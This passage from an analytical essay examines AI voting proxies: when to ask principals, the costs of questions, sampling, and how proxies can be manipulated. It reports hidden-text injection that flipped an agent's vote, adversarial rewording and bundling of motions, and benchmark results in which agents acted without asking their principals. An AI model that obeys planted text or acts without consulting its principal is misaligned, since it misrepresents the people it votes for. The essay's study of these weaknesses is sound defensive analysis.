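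Barnett (2020) argues in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* that the chance of changing the outcome justifies voting under two conditions. One concerns the probability of casting the decisive vote, and the other is that the better candidate's average benefit to society must be at least twice what voting costs the individual. The second condition is stricter for a question than for a vote. If asking raises the chance of a right vote from 60% to 95%, it is worth 0.7 times as much as casting a vote that is certain to be right, so by Barnett's reasoning the average benefit should be nearly three times the cost of the question.

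This argument is sound within limits, but a proxy could easily misuse it. Maria might be wrong about what helps her neighbours, many of whom will vote the other way. If she has a 60% chance of being right, the $10,000 falls to $2,000 and the value of the question to $4.38. Benefits to others also add nothing to the value of asking when the result is certain. Gelman, Silver and Edlin say that people in New York, California and Texas need a reason to vote other than the chance of changing the outcome. The proxy also doesn't know that Maria values a dollar for a neighbour as much as ten cents for herself, but it could ask her once, when she sets it up. An operator that assumed its users were generous could justify sending them almost any number of questions.

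### One rule for 250 proxies

One commenter on Gelman's post argued that the calculation compares the wrong alternatives. If voting were irrational because a single vote hardly matters, he said, all rational people would stay at home and get a worse result than if they had voted. Gelman replied that he was describing one voter's decision and that other people can make their own. He seems to be right about human voters, because Maria's neighbours don't stay at home just because she does. But an operator that writes a rule for thousands of proxies chooses for all of them at once.

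In the cooperative example, 200 of the 250 silent principals would favour the mast. If a question costs $1 and each proxy values its own question at 88 cents, none of them asks. If the proxies then all guess that their principals oppose the mast, it fails by 400 to 600 despite having 600 supporters.

Asking Maria alone would have changed that to 401 against 599. Her proxy was right that one answer was worth less than a dollar. But together the 250 proxies decide the result whenever the other 750 members split more evenly than two to one. If each silent principal has $500 at stake, the wrong result costs the 200 supporters $100,000 and saves the 50 opponents $25,000, a net loss of $75,000. Proxies that vote alike at 62% accuracy take the minority's side on about three such motions in ten, so knowing which side most of their principals are on would be worth about $22,500 to the group. The values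 the proxies calculated separately add up to $219.

This matters even if proxies don't vote in perfect unison. If their errors were independent, their 143 or so yes votes would typically vary by about 8, and the mast, with 400 votes from other members, needs just over 100 from the proxies. If any two proxies' votes have a correlation of 0.1, the typical variation rises from 8 votes to 39, and the mast fails about one time in seven. At that correlation, 250 proxies average out their errors no better than ten independent ones would. The correlation for real voting proxies is unknown, but the digital twins' shared lean on deportations and the similar wording of Habermolt's opinions suggest that it is above zero.

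### Asking a sample

The operator can find a shared error by asking 25 of the 250 silent principals, picked at random, about the mast. If 80% of the 250 are in favour, a majority of the 25 will say they are in favour more than 99% of the time, even if one answer in twenty is wrong. At $1 a question, this costs $25, compared with $250 for asking all of them.

The 25 who answer get the votes they asked for. It is less clear how the other 225 proxies should use those answers, because the sample shows how a typical principal would vote but not how Maria would. For simplicity, the table applies each method to all 250.

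| How the proxies vote | Yes–no | Right votes for the 200 supporters | Right votes for the 50 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess independently, 62% accurate | 143–107 | 124 | 31 |
| All follow the sample's majority | 250–0 | 200 | 0 |
| Split 80 to 20, at random | 200–50 | 160 | 10 |

Following the majority gets the most votes right, 200 out of 250, but it misrepresents all the opponents. It can also produce the wrong result when the silent principals are closely divided. Suppose they favour the mast by only 130 to 120, and the other members oppose it by 400 to 350. A full count would reject the mast by 520 to 480. If all 250 proxies follow their principals' narrow majority, the mast passes by 600 to 400, because a majority of ten among the silent principals has outweighed a majority of 50 among the other members.

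Splitting the votes in the sample's proportions avoids this, but it needs a larger sample when the result is close. With 25 answers, the estimate of yes votes among the 250 is typically off by about 24, so the mast in the last example would wrongly pass about one time in five. With 100 answers, the typical error is about ten votes, and the mast would wrongly pass about one time in fifty. An operator could start with 25 people and ask more people only if the result looks close.

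A random split treats principals as interchangeable, which is odd for a personal proxy. Maria's proxy can do better by using the sample to correct the model's assumption about masts, then adjusting the result to fit her record. If 20 of the 25 are in favour, the odds that any other silent principal is in favour start at 4 to 1. Suppose people who worry about repairs, as Maria does, are twice as common among the mast's opponents as among its supporters. Her odds of being in favour fall to 4 to 2, a 67% chance. If such people were five times as common among opponents, her odds would be 4 to 5, and the proxy should vote no.

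How much weight a principal's record should get depends on how much it reveals. To overturn the sample, Maria's record has to be more than four times as typical of an opponent as of a supporter. The twin studies suggest that few records are that telling, so most opponents would still get a yes vote. The operator also has to learn from the sample which facts go with opposition, and five no answers are too few for that. It could give 50 no votes to the principals whose records look most like an opponent's, which would keep the total accurate and match votes to views better than a random draw. But some proxies would then vote no for people who, by the proxies' own estimates, probably want the mast. Maria, with an estimated 67% chance of wanting it, might be one of them. It may be better to ask principals like her a second round of questions.

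Sampling also gives the people who answer more power than everyone else. If the proxies split their votes in proportion to the answers, each of the 25 answers moves ten votes. If all the proxies follow the sample's majority, the sample works like a small committee in control of a voting bloc. *Voting Power and Voting Blocs* (Leech and Leech, 2004) analyses how this arrangement affects members' power in a hypothetical legislature of 100. A member's influence is the chance of deciding the bloc's position multiplied by the chance that the bloc decides the vote. When nobody knows beforehand how the sample will divide, each answer has about a 4% chance of breaking a tie among the other 24, and the bloc of 250 nearly always wins. An ordinary member of the cooperative has about a half-percent chance of breaking a tie.

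A random draw makes this fair over many motions, since everybody has the same chance of being picked. It also lets Event Horizon ask some of its users on close votes instead of abstaining. In both cases, the people drawn have to reply. If only ten of the 25 do, and those ten live on the top floor, directly under the planned mast, the operator will cast 250 votes based on the views of top-floor residents.

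## What questions cost the principal, and how to ask fewer

People who get too many questions stop replying, so an operator has to be careful about how often it asks its principals. The cost of a question, *c*, has so far been an assumed figure, such as $1. It has several parts, and a proxy can reduce most of them.

### What Maria gives up when she answers

Time is the easiest cost to express in dollars. If Maria values an hour at $20, the bare "for or against?" question that cost her 50 cents takes a minute and a half, and the $3 briefing on the lease takes nine minutes. An answer about the mast was worth $3.50, or ten and a half minutes of her time.

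Interruptions also burden the principal, and a message during dinner is more disruptive than the same message on a quiet morning. There seems to be no measured figure for this burden that a voting proxy could use. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that weighs each question against the burden of asking it, but they set the size of that burden themselves. In one of their tests, short messages carry no penalty, and longer ones carry a penalty that grows with every extra word.

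Fatigue lowers *q*, the chance that the vote is right once Maria has answered. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research on "satisficing", in which people answer with less care as a questionnaire wears on. The twentieth question of an evening therefore takes as much of Maria's time as the first but is less useful.

Maria may also have to reveal things she would rather keep private. Perhaps she wants the lease income because she is behind with her rent. *RPS* (2026) describes how people hold back such facts for social and psychological reasons, and gives a questioning model the goal of recovering all of them. That might help a doctor, but it is the wrong goal for a proxy, which needs Maria's vote and can often do without her reasons. But her vote on the mast, without her reasons, gives the proxy little evidence of how she would vote on anything else.

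Finally, Maria took on a proxy partly to stop thinking about motions, and every question takes away some of that relief, even if she never replies.

### A year of ballots

Levine's owner of a diversified portfolio gets hundreds of questions a year. If there are 300, bare questions at a minute and a half each would take seven and a half hours, or $150 of the owner's time. Nine-minute briefings would take 45 hours and cost $900. An answer was worth less than a fiftieth of a cent to the owner of 100 shares in the earlier example, so 300 answers would be worth about five cents.

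Even that is generous, because it assumed a close contest. Management's resolutions at large and mid-sized American companies got 95.6% support on average in 2025, according to Morningstar's *US Proxy-Voting Trends*. Shareholders' proposals averaged 27.9% in 2026 (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*).

A DAO member has fewer ballots but more to read. If a DAO holds three votes a week, and each proposal takes 15 minutes to read along with its forum debate, the reading would take the member 39 hours a year. Answering the proxy's questions without that reading would take about four hours, or more if somebody submits a large number of extra proposals.

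### One answer for many ballots

Most of these ballots resemble one another. According to Morningstar, about 78% of management resolutions are director elections and about 8% are votes on executive pay. If the 300 ballots follow that pattern, the proxy could decide about 258 of them using two principles, one for directors and one for pay. Two nine-minute conversations to establish those principles and 42 bare questions about the remaining ballots would take 81 minutes instead of seven and a half hours.

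Such a question is worth the total of what it adds on every motion it affects. Suppose Maria explains how she weighs low rents against the look of the building, and this raises the proxy's accuracy from 60% to 75% on ten motions like the one about the mast. Her answer is worth $1.50 per motion, or $15 in total, compared with $3.50 for a question about the mast alone.

But a principle can be too general to help. Xu and colleagues cite research in which general moral values predicted everyday behaviour less well than values tied to a particular context. In their tests, people's answers to 18 abstract questions about the world, such as whether it is safe or dangerous, improved predictions of their opinions on medicine, science and risk by only 2.0 percentage points. So the proxy should ask about principles closely related to the votes it will cast. The answer to "Would you re-elect a director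 who misses meetings?" will settle more votes than the answer to "Do you trust people in authority?"

### Choosing between two questions

Suppose Maria's proxy can ask her one short question, but not about the mast itself, because the lease terms aren't out yet. It could ask whether she'd mind seeing equipment on the roof, or whether she's worried about next year's rent. Of every 100 members with records like hers, 60 would want the mast and 40 wouldn't. The table gives invented answers for the two groups.

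| | Would you mind seeing equipment on the roof? | Are you worried about next year's rent? |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who say yes | 12 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Opponents who say yes | 32 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Chance she wants the mast after a yes | 27% | 71% |
| Chance she wants the mast after a no | 86% | 52% |
| Expected information | 0.27 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Accuracy after asking | 80% | 60% |
| Value of the answer | $2.00 | $0.00 |

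If the proxy asks a member about equipment, it votes no when the answer is yes, which is right for 32 members, and votes yes when the answer is no, which is right for 48. Asking raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, which is worth $2.00 on a motion like the one about the mast.

The question about rent also has some expected information, meaning that an answer would, on average, reduce the proxy's uncertainty. But the proxy would vote yes whichever answer Maria gave, so asking wouldn't improve its vote on this motion. A proxy that kept asking until its uncertainty was low enough would waste her time on questions like this one.

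Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built their assistant, REVOIR, to avoid that. It lists several things the user might want, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks only if it expects the result to improve enough to justify the question. On ambiguous factual queries, two alternatives that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave about equally good answers but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions with one of the models. In a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did better than an assistant that always asked. Language models played the users in all of these tests, so the results don't show how much the questions would annoy people.

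Xu and colleagues' system estimates a person's values from their answers so far, then asks the remaining question it expects to provide the most information about the particular answers it has to predict. It stops when it expects the next question to provide much less information than the first one did. On the World Values Survey, a large international poll, it stopped after about eight of the 131 available questions. Those eight gave it 94% of the improvement that the whole questionnaire would have given, and the first two gave it 70%. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single scale, achieved at most 42%.

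The improvement was small, though. Xu and colleagues' system beat the standard test by 1.65 percentage points, which implies that the full questionnaire raised accuracy by only about three points. On a second survey, about eight of 33 questions gave 62.5% of the possible improvement. The system learned how answers correlate from nearly 4,000 other people, and a cooperative has no such data on masts, boilers and bicycle rooms.

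Other recent systems let a language model write its own questions. *BED-LLM* (2025) chooses the questions expected to yield the most information, and it produced better film recommendations than prompting a model to ask questions, again with simulated users. The trained questioner in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) begins with broad subjects such as genre and moves on to details such as special effects. This order also suits a proxy, since broad answers apply to more ballots. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studies how models' own preferences about what to find out affect the sequence of questions they ask. If an operator runs every proxy on one model, the proxies might all neglect the same subjects.

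### Grouping questions and keeping to a budget

Asking several questions at once means fewer interruptions. Suppose each question costs Maria 50 cents, 30 for the interruption and 20 for answering. Ten separate questions cost her $5.00, while ten in one message cost $2.30.

Fatigue can cancel the saving from batching. If *q* is five percentage points lower on average in the batch, Maria loses 50 cents on every motion as important as the mast, or $5.00 over ten. If the ten motions are a tenth as important, she loses only 50 cents in total, and batching is still well worth it. So the proxy should collect minor questions into one message and ask about major motions separately. It should put the most valuable question first in case she stops halfway.

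Suppose Maria's proxy has five motions to consider and 11 minutes of her time. A yearly time budget protects her if the proxy underestimates how much its questions burden her.

| Motion | *π* | *s* | *m* | *q* | Value, 2*πs*(*q* − *m*) | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle room | 0.010 | $80 | 0.50 | 0.95 | $0.72 | 1 | $0.72 |
| Repair fund | 0.004 | $300 | 0.75 | 0.95 | $0.48 | 1 | $0.48 |
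| Mast | 0.010 | $500 | 0.60 | 0.95 | $3.50 | 9 | $0.39 |
| Stairwell colour | 0.012 | $10 | 0.50 | 0.95 | $0.11 | 0.5 | $0.22 |
| New boiler | 0.0005 | $2,000 | 0.55 | 0.90 | $0.70 | 10 | $0.07 |

The boiler matters most to Maria, but nearly everyone expects that motion to pass, so her vote is unlikely to affect it. The first three questions use up the 11 minutes and are worth $4.70. If she allowed only four minutes, the proxy could still ask about the bicycle room, the repair fund and the mast, using the bare question for the mast, which takes a minute and a half and is worth $1.50.

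Motions arrive one at a time, so the proxy has to decide whether to ask Maria about the mast in March without knowing what will come up in October. If the cooperative votes on 40 motions a year and Maria allows five questions, the proxy can start with a threshold for asking that only one in eight of last year's motions would have met. It can lower the threshold late in the year if it has questions left.

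### Voting first and correcting later

The proxy can also tell Maria how it plans to vote and let her correct it before the deadline, so she has to reply only when it is wrong.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this idea on the factual queries. When the simulated user could correct a bad answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer clarifications (questions plus corrections) than any other method in the comparison. But the simulated user normally objected when an answer missed the point, and Maria may not read the notice carefully enough to object. On Habermolt, which sends its users weekly review emails, 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion.

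Suppose she glances at every notice, which costs her 20 cents, but catches only half of the wrong votes, and each correction costs another 50 cents. A proxy with 60% confidence then reaches 80% accuracy at an average cost of 30 cents. Asking her directly raises accuracy to 95% and costs $1. For the mast, sending a notice gains her $1.70 over a silent guess, and asking gains her $2.50. The notice would do better than asking only if she caught more than about 70% of the wrong votes.

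Sending a notice can be the best option on smaller matters. With *π* at 0.01 and the same costs, the proxy should guess without telling her when the stakes are below $75, send a notice when they are between $75 and about $233, and ask when they are higher.

A provisional vote works only while Maria can still change it. If the rules don't let voters replace a ballot, the proxy should hold the vote until shortly before the deadline. In a DAO that displays votes as they come in, waiting also keeps other members from reacting to a guess before Maria can correct it. Some held votes will miss the deadline because of technical faults, so the proxy should leave a margin.

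### Agents that skip the question

All of these rules depend on the proxy stopping to ask. Pochampally's DelegationBench, from October 2026, tested whether agents do this in 156 short scenarios. The scenarios cover files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and computer code, but not voting. In each one, a model reads an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and chooses to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

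In a second test, the models had to carry out 48 of the scenarios as tasks, using simulated tools. All ten stopped to ask less often than they had in their judgements. The largest drop was for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. The cause of the drop is unknown because the two tests differed in several ways. For example, the task version hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission. Still, an operator can't assume that a proxy will consult Maria about the mast just because its model chose to ask in a judgement test. This is another reason to use a fixed threshold for when to ask.

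Most of the scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. Models went ahead 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible. Most of them went ahead almost equally often whether or not other people would see the result. A proxy that behaved the same way might guess as readily in a published vote as in a secret ballot, although a wrong vote under Maria's name could embarrass her. Each feature appeared in only three kinds of situation, so this evidence is limited.

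Pochampally also answered the agents' questions with a standard "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agents then acted after 97.5% of the simple requests for permission, but after only a third of the questions about timing. Maria can't answer "Shall I vote for the lease now, or wait for the engineer's report?" with a yes either, so a proxy should put only one decision in each question. If it needs to know what she wants, it should ask "Do you want the mast?" rather than "May I vote for it?"

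### When the question shapes the answer

Even if a question is clear, Maria's answer may not reflect a view she already held. Smith showed that adding a "don't know" option can change the answers people give, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser showed that presenting one choice as the existing one can do the same.

A proxy can cause the same problem unintentionally. "Would you accept a telephone mast in return for lower rents?" and "Would you let a telephone company drill into the roof?" may describe the same lease. If the proxy has just asked Maria about her rent, she may have money in mind when it asks about the mast. A notice such as "I plan to vote yes" also suggests an answer, which is another reason to expect her to miss some wrong votes.

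An operator can measure part of this effect. Suppose it puts the first wording to 125 of the 250 silent principals, chosen at random, and the second to the other 125. If 70% say yes to the first and 50% to the second, at least a fifth of the principals would probably change their answer with the wording. For those people, an answer to one wording may predict their considered view no better than a coin toss. If so, and *q* is 0.95 for everyone else, the average *q* falls to 0.86, and the value of asking about the mast falls from $3.50 to $2.60.

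These errors also go in the same direction. About 175 of the 250 principals would say yes if they all got the first wording, and about 125 if they all got the second, so the operator's choice of words would move 50 votes. Using each wording for half of the principals makes the errors partly cancel, and giving everyone the best reason on each side would be better still. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) leaves room for indifference by instructing one questioning model to offer graded answers and to omit from the user's profile anything on which the user has no strong preference.

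*q* is harder to define for someone who had no view before the question. If Maria makes up her mind while reading about the lease, her answer has no earlier opinion to match. One could count the answer as right if she would keep it after seeing the other side's description. An operator could roughly estimate *q* by showing a few principals that description a week later and measuring the share who keep their answers. Some people would object that a view Maria forms in conversation is as much her own as any other, and Sylvia, whose talk with her avatar helped her build a solid view, would probably agree. But the objection is weaker if a different conversation would have led Maria just as easily to the opposite view.

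Asking can also make a principal care about the outcome of a vote. Maria may not care about the colour of the stairwell until her proxy asks about it, and then be disappointed if her choice loses.

### How much people choose to reveal

Principals can decide how much to tell a proxy, and their decisions may depend on what other people reveal. In *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Chen, Huang and Luo (2025) model two members of a team, each with an AI representative. The representative starts from an assumption *μ* about what people in general want. If the member's true preference is *θ*, the representative will on average express

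*λθ* + (1 − *λ*)*μ*,

where *λ* rises from 0 to 1 as the member reveals more. The team's decision is the average of the two representatives' positions. Each member loses the square of the distance between that decision and their own preference, plus the cost of what they revealed.

Suppose each member's preference is three points away from the model's assumption. With the cost function in Chen and colleagues' simulations, the result depends on whether the two are on the same side.

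| | Same side | Opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| Share each member reveals | 67% | 89% |
| Cost to each member | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Decision, in points from the model's assumption | 2 | 0 |
| Average of their true preferences | 3 | 0 |

Members on the same side rely on each other to explain, so they reveal too little and get less than they both want. Opponents reveal more because each wants to stop the other from moving the decision away from their own view. In this symmetrical case their efforts cancel out, and they would have got the same decision without any effort if both had said nothing.

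A member whose preference is close to the model's assumption has little reason to reveal anything. With these costs, that includes anyone within one point of the assumption if the other member is silent. People with unusual views have to spend more time and give up more privacy to be represented properly, so in a cooperative, the members whom proxies predict worst would also have to do the most to correct them.

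Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody reveals everything, but this follows directly from their model's assumption that full disclosure is infinitely burdensome. They also didn't test the model on people. In a cooperative of 1,001 members, each person's disclosure would affect the result far less than in a team of two, so members on the same side might leave even more of the explaining to others. An operator could reduce this temptation by not using one principal's answers to predict another's views, but then it couldn't question a sample of members to learn about the rest.

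### Fund investors who can vote for themselves

Pass-through voting is the largest existing attempt to consult principals. Fund investors who don't respond to the offer leave the decision to the fund.

Malenko and Malenko (2023) ask in *Voting Choice* when investors benefit from being able to choose between voting themselves and leaving the vote to their fund manager. In their model, a proposal has a value that is the same for everyone, such as its effect on profits, and a personal value that depends on each investor's tastes. The fund manager has some information about the common value. If all investors want the same thing, giving them the choice is better than having the manager cast every vote or making every investor vote. Investors who know something useful vote for themselves, and the rest leave it to the manager.

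When tastes differ, giving investors the choice can leave them worse off as a group. Suppose the mast is worth $100 to everyone if the roof can bear it and costs everyone $100 if it can't. A member who dislikes the look of masts as much as losing $150 should oppose it either way. A member who dislikes it by only $30 should support it if the roof is sound, and so needs to know what the engineer found. If such members vote on their tastes without reading the engineer's report, they make a bad decision more likely for everyone. Malenko and Malenko find that investors keep their votes too often because they ignore this effect on others. If many investors keep their votes, the manager also has less reason to study the proposals.

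Investors sometimes leave too many votes with the manager. This can happen when a few investors have very strong tastes and the rest are moderate, because a moderate investor who delegates may help the manager outvote those with strong tastes.

An AI proxy might avoid part of this problem by reading the engineer's report itself and asking Maria only how much she would mind the mast. That question is also shorter than asking whether the roof will hold, but the risk of a shared misreading remains.

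In research by Vanguard (2026), 57% of investors said they wanted to take part in voting programmes, but far fewer have joined Vanguard's own. About 40,000 took part in the 2024 season, and Vanguard (2025) counted more than 82,000 by July 2025. In September, Vanguard (2026) announced that participation had grown more than sixfold, to over half a million. That was still only about 2.3% of the 22 million investors that Vanguard (2026) had reported as eligible in February. Investors who join choose one policy, which then applies to every participating fund, so the burden of answering can't explain all of the gap. Many investors may not know about the offer, and others may like the idea of having a say more than they like using it.

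Take-up is higher where the offer is easier to reach or the investor has more at stake. In August 2025, Vanguard (2025) expected take-up to pass 10% among clients who held the funds directly in its own brokerage accounts. In June 2026, BlackRock clients with $923 billion of the $3.96 trillion in eligible assets, or about 23%, were using the choice. BlackRock began with institutions, such as pension funds, and measures assets instead of people, so a few large clients can raise its figure substantially.

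Only 2.3% of the investors who joined Vanguard's programme in 2024 chose the option of not voting. People who join a voting programme are more likely than others to want a vote, so this figure is weak evidence about the millions who never replied. But it suggests that few principals would choose abstention if an operator offered it as one of several standing instructions.

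## Manipulating proxies through wording and agendas

Whether a proxy infers, asks or abstains, it starts from a description of the motion, usually written by someone who wants the motion to pass. If Maria had told her proxy that she wants no equipment on the roof, the wording would hardly matter, because the proxy would only have to establish that a mast is equipment. Without that instruction, it has to work out which of her recorded wishes the motion affects. A motion "to secure new income and hold down rents" leads the proxy to her wish for low rents, but the same lease could be described as a motion "to allow a 20-year installation on an ageing roof", which would lead it to her worry about repairs. The drafter doesn't need to know anything about Maria to do this, and the same words reach the other 249 proxies whose principals have never mentioned masts.

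### How wording and order affect human voters

Human voters are open to the same influence. Hastings and Cann (2014), in *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions*, found that a ballot question's title strongly affected votes, even on a hotly contested issue that voters understood fairly well. In the survey experiment *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?*, wording could also shift votes on contentious questions about individual rights, but the effect shrank greatly when participants learned which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side. Endorsements seem to substitute for knowledge. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, found that, on California's Proposition 7, voters who could recall endorsements voted much like those who could recall basic facts about the measure.

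Official wording isn't neutral either. Before a Pennsylvania referendum on letting the legislature end a disaster emergency without the governor's approval, Yost compared the official question with a simpler one written by his polling team (*Ballot Initiative Experiment*). The official question got less support.

The order of candidates on a ballot can mislead voters without anyone intending it. Some North Carolina ballots showed candidates' parties in certain contests but not in the judicial ones, so voters guessed the judges' parties from the order in the labelled contests. *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes* (2025) estimates that when the judicial contests listed the parties in a different order, 12.0% of Democratic partisan voters and 15.4% of Republican ones voted for the wrong candidate. These estimates are rough (the Democratic figure could be anywhere from 5% to 19%), but a proxy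 with little information could make the same mistake.

In a DAO, a proposal's author writes the text, chooses the options and sets their order. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, analysed 127,281 proposals on Snapshot, a widely used voting platform. Options that the author voted for got a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than similar options. About a third of that difference came from the author's own tokens and the rest from other voters. Options that expressed approval got 27.1 points more, and options listed first got 7.7 points more. These are associations, and authors may propose what other members already want. Snapshot normally displays the author's vote and the running totals while voting is open, so a proxy can read both before it decides.

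### Hall's two agents

The political scientist Andrew Hall, who writes Free Systems, tried to manipulate two agents he had built. One was the personal delegate that had agreed with him about Microsoft's human rights report. Hall added text to the proposal that a human reader would not notice, making false claims about who supported it. The delegate then switched to recommending a vote in favour. According to Free Systems, current models often detect such tampering but sometimes miss it.

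He based the other agent's instructions on the principles of ISS, one of two firms that together control more than 90% of the market for shareholder voting advice. This agent agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 real shareholder proposals. Hall then openly reworded proposals. A version of the agent without the ISS principles changed its votes in response to various rewordings, while the version with them kept its votes in most cases. One exception was a proposal, opposed by ISS, that Disney report figures on its diversity efforts. The agent switched to supporting the proposal after Hall added a section claiming that institutional investors considered the subject a priority and that major asset managers had backed it.

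The contrast between the two versions supports the idea that proxies are easiest to sway when they have no instructions to apply. But these are one researcher's demonstrations, and they are weak evidence of how often manipulation would succeed. Hall was looking for a version that worked, and he doesn't report how many he tried. He also concedes that the added section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal. Rewording the ISS principles to stress long-term shareholder value instead of accountability to stakeholders also noticeably changed how often the agent agreed with ISS, so whoever writes the instructions takes on some of the drafter's influence.

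An interested party can influence a proxy without changing the ballot. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, Hall describes asking models for voting advice in Japan. All of them told users with left-of-centre views to vote for the Communist Party. He explains that the major Japanese news outlets block AI models, while the party's large newspaper is open to them. A proxy that searches for information about masts might likewise find mostly the telephone company's brochures.

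### Controlled tests of wording

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched pairs of questions on ten contentious topics. When the questions in a pair differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took opposite sides in 16.9% of pairs. The three closed models did so in 4.2%. Changing a question's premise, for example from pressure on public services to economic growth, had a larger effect. It shifted answers by 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 points for loaded terms. Part of the premise effect may be reasonable, since a premise can also be an argument.

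These models were stating their own positions, not predicting a principal's vote. In a separate test, the models read a short biography of the user. Their answers moved towards the user's stated ideology, which affected them much more than the user's race, gender, age or education did. A clear statement from a principal can therefore steer a model, but Macmillan-Scott and colleagues didn't combine the biographies with the loaded terms, so they didn't test how well such a statement protects against loaded wording.

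Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a far larger effect using a puzzle about a vote. Everyone chooses A or B. Those who choose A always survive, and those who choose B die if too few others join them. When the wording emphasized that A guarantees one's own survival, 82 models chose B in 4.3% of trials. When it emphasized that everyone survives if most people choose B, they chose B in 68.8%. Mistral's models went from 0% to 100%, and DeepSeek's only from 25% to 35%. But these results come from a single pair of texts, and the second leaves the reader to infer that A is always safe. They show how much a drafter can gain by leaving a fact unstated, and probably overstate the effect of ordinary rewording.

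Giving a model more facts only partly reduces the effect of wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe option and a gamble, with outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost. They could open up to four cards with further information. The cards narrowed the difference in choices between the two wordings in most models, but the difference was within 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. The same paper cites a study in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to this kind of framing, so an operator has to test the model it plans to use.

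Rewording the instructions to the model seems to matter less. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested different wordings on models that were answering 92 policy questions as American voters. Agreement between versions averaged about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which on evenly divided yes-or-no questions means the same answer about 85% of the time. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) had models vote on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions and found that the larger ones rarely changed their votes when the instructions changed. But an interested party writes the motion, not the instructions. In the same study, changing only the party named as the sponsor did change votes, and most models became less supportive of motions attributed to right-wing parties.

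The effect of a named source depends on who it is. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), attributing a statement to "a person" or to a language model changed agreement by less than one percentage point. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) varied the endorser's rank in *Who Endorsed It?*, giving eleven models exam questions followed by one line saying that somebody thought a particular answer was right. One small DeepSeek model got 54% of a set of medical questions right without any endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 when a board-certified physician did. The physician's endorsement also made the model more confident in its wrong answers. A false endorsement could therefore reverse a proxy's guess about Maria and raise its confidence above the threshold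 for voting without her.

### Which option comes first

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FlockVote*, simulated American voters with a model from April 2024. One simulated voter, an elderly woman in Pennsylvania, had a 50% chance of voting for Harris and a 30% chance of voting for Trump when Trump's name came first. When Harris's name came first, the two percentages swapped. This looks more like having no preference than like changing her mind.

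*Utility Engineering* (2025) finds that order effects are concentrated in preferences the model holds with low confidence, and suggests they may be how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) also found that order changes a model's answer more often when the model is less certain. These findings are probably the most direct evidence that issues the principal hasn't addressed are the easiest to manipulate, although neither study involved voting proxies.

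The size and direction of the effect vary. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the first option had an advantage of only 2.1 percentage points, and for 82.7% of question-model pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 runs. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), models answering as particular kinds of people favoured later options, and reversing the scale moved their average answers by about a fifth of its length. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' choices shift towards the top of the list as it gets longer.

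Cues other than order may be more useful to a manipulator. In a test of Google's Gemma 4, *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that the way a text presented its source had about four times the effect of order. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that position affected most models less than it affected people, but showing how many others had recommended an option changed the choices of every model tested. A DAO's running vote totals could have a similar effect on proxies.

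Average effects also understate what a determined drafter can do. The telephone company could run the same model as the proxies, try many versions of the motion and submit the one that works best. If each version had an independent 4.2% chance of reversing a vote, 20 versions would give a 58% chance of at least one reversal. The real chance is probably lower, because some votes are hard to reverse with any wording. But if all 250 proxies use that model, one successful wording could change most of their votes.

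### Bundling and the order of votes

Whoever sets the agenda can exploit a proxy's rules without loaded wording. Balietti and colleagues cite theories going back to the 1970s showing that the right to draw up the options gives power even when a majority makes the final decision.

Suppose the board combines the mast with urgent repairs to the stairwell. Maria has told her proxy that she wants prompt repairs, so she now appears to have a stated view on the motion. The proxy estimates a 90% chance that she would vote yes, so it votes yes instead of asking, abstaining or applying a default. But if the repairs are worth $200 to her and the mast would cost her $300, she would vote no. Bundling exploits inference because the proxy has strong evidence about the repairs but not about the mast, which matters more to her. *Training AI to Govern for Us* warns that today's agents have little understanding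 of how their principals would trade one issue off against another.

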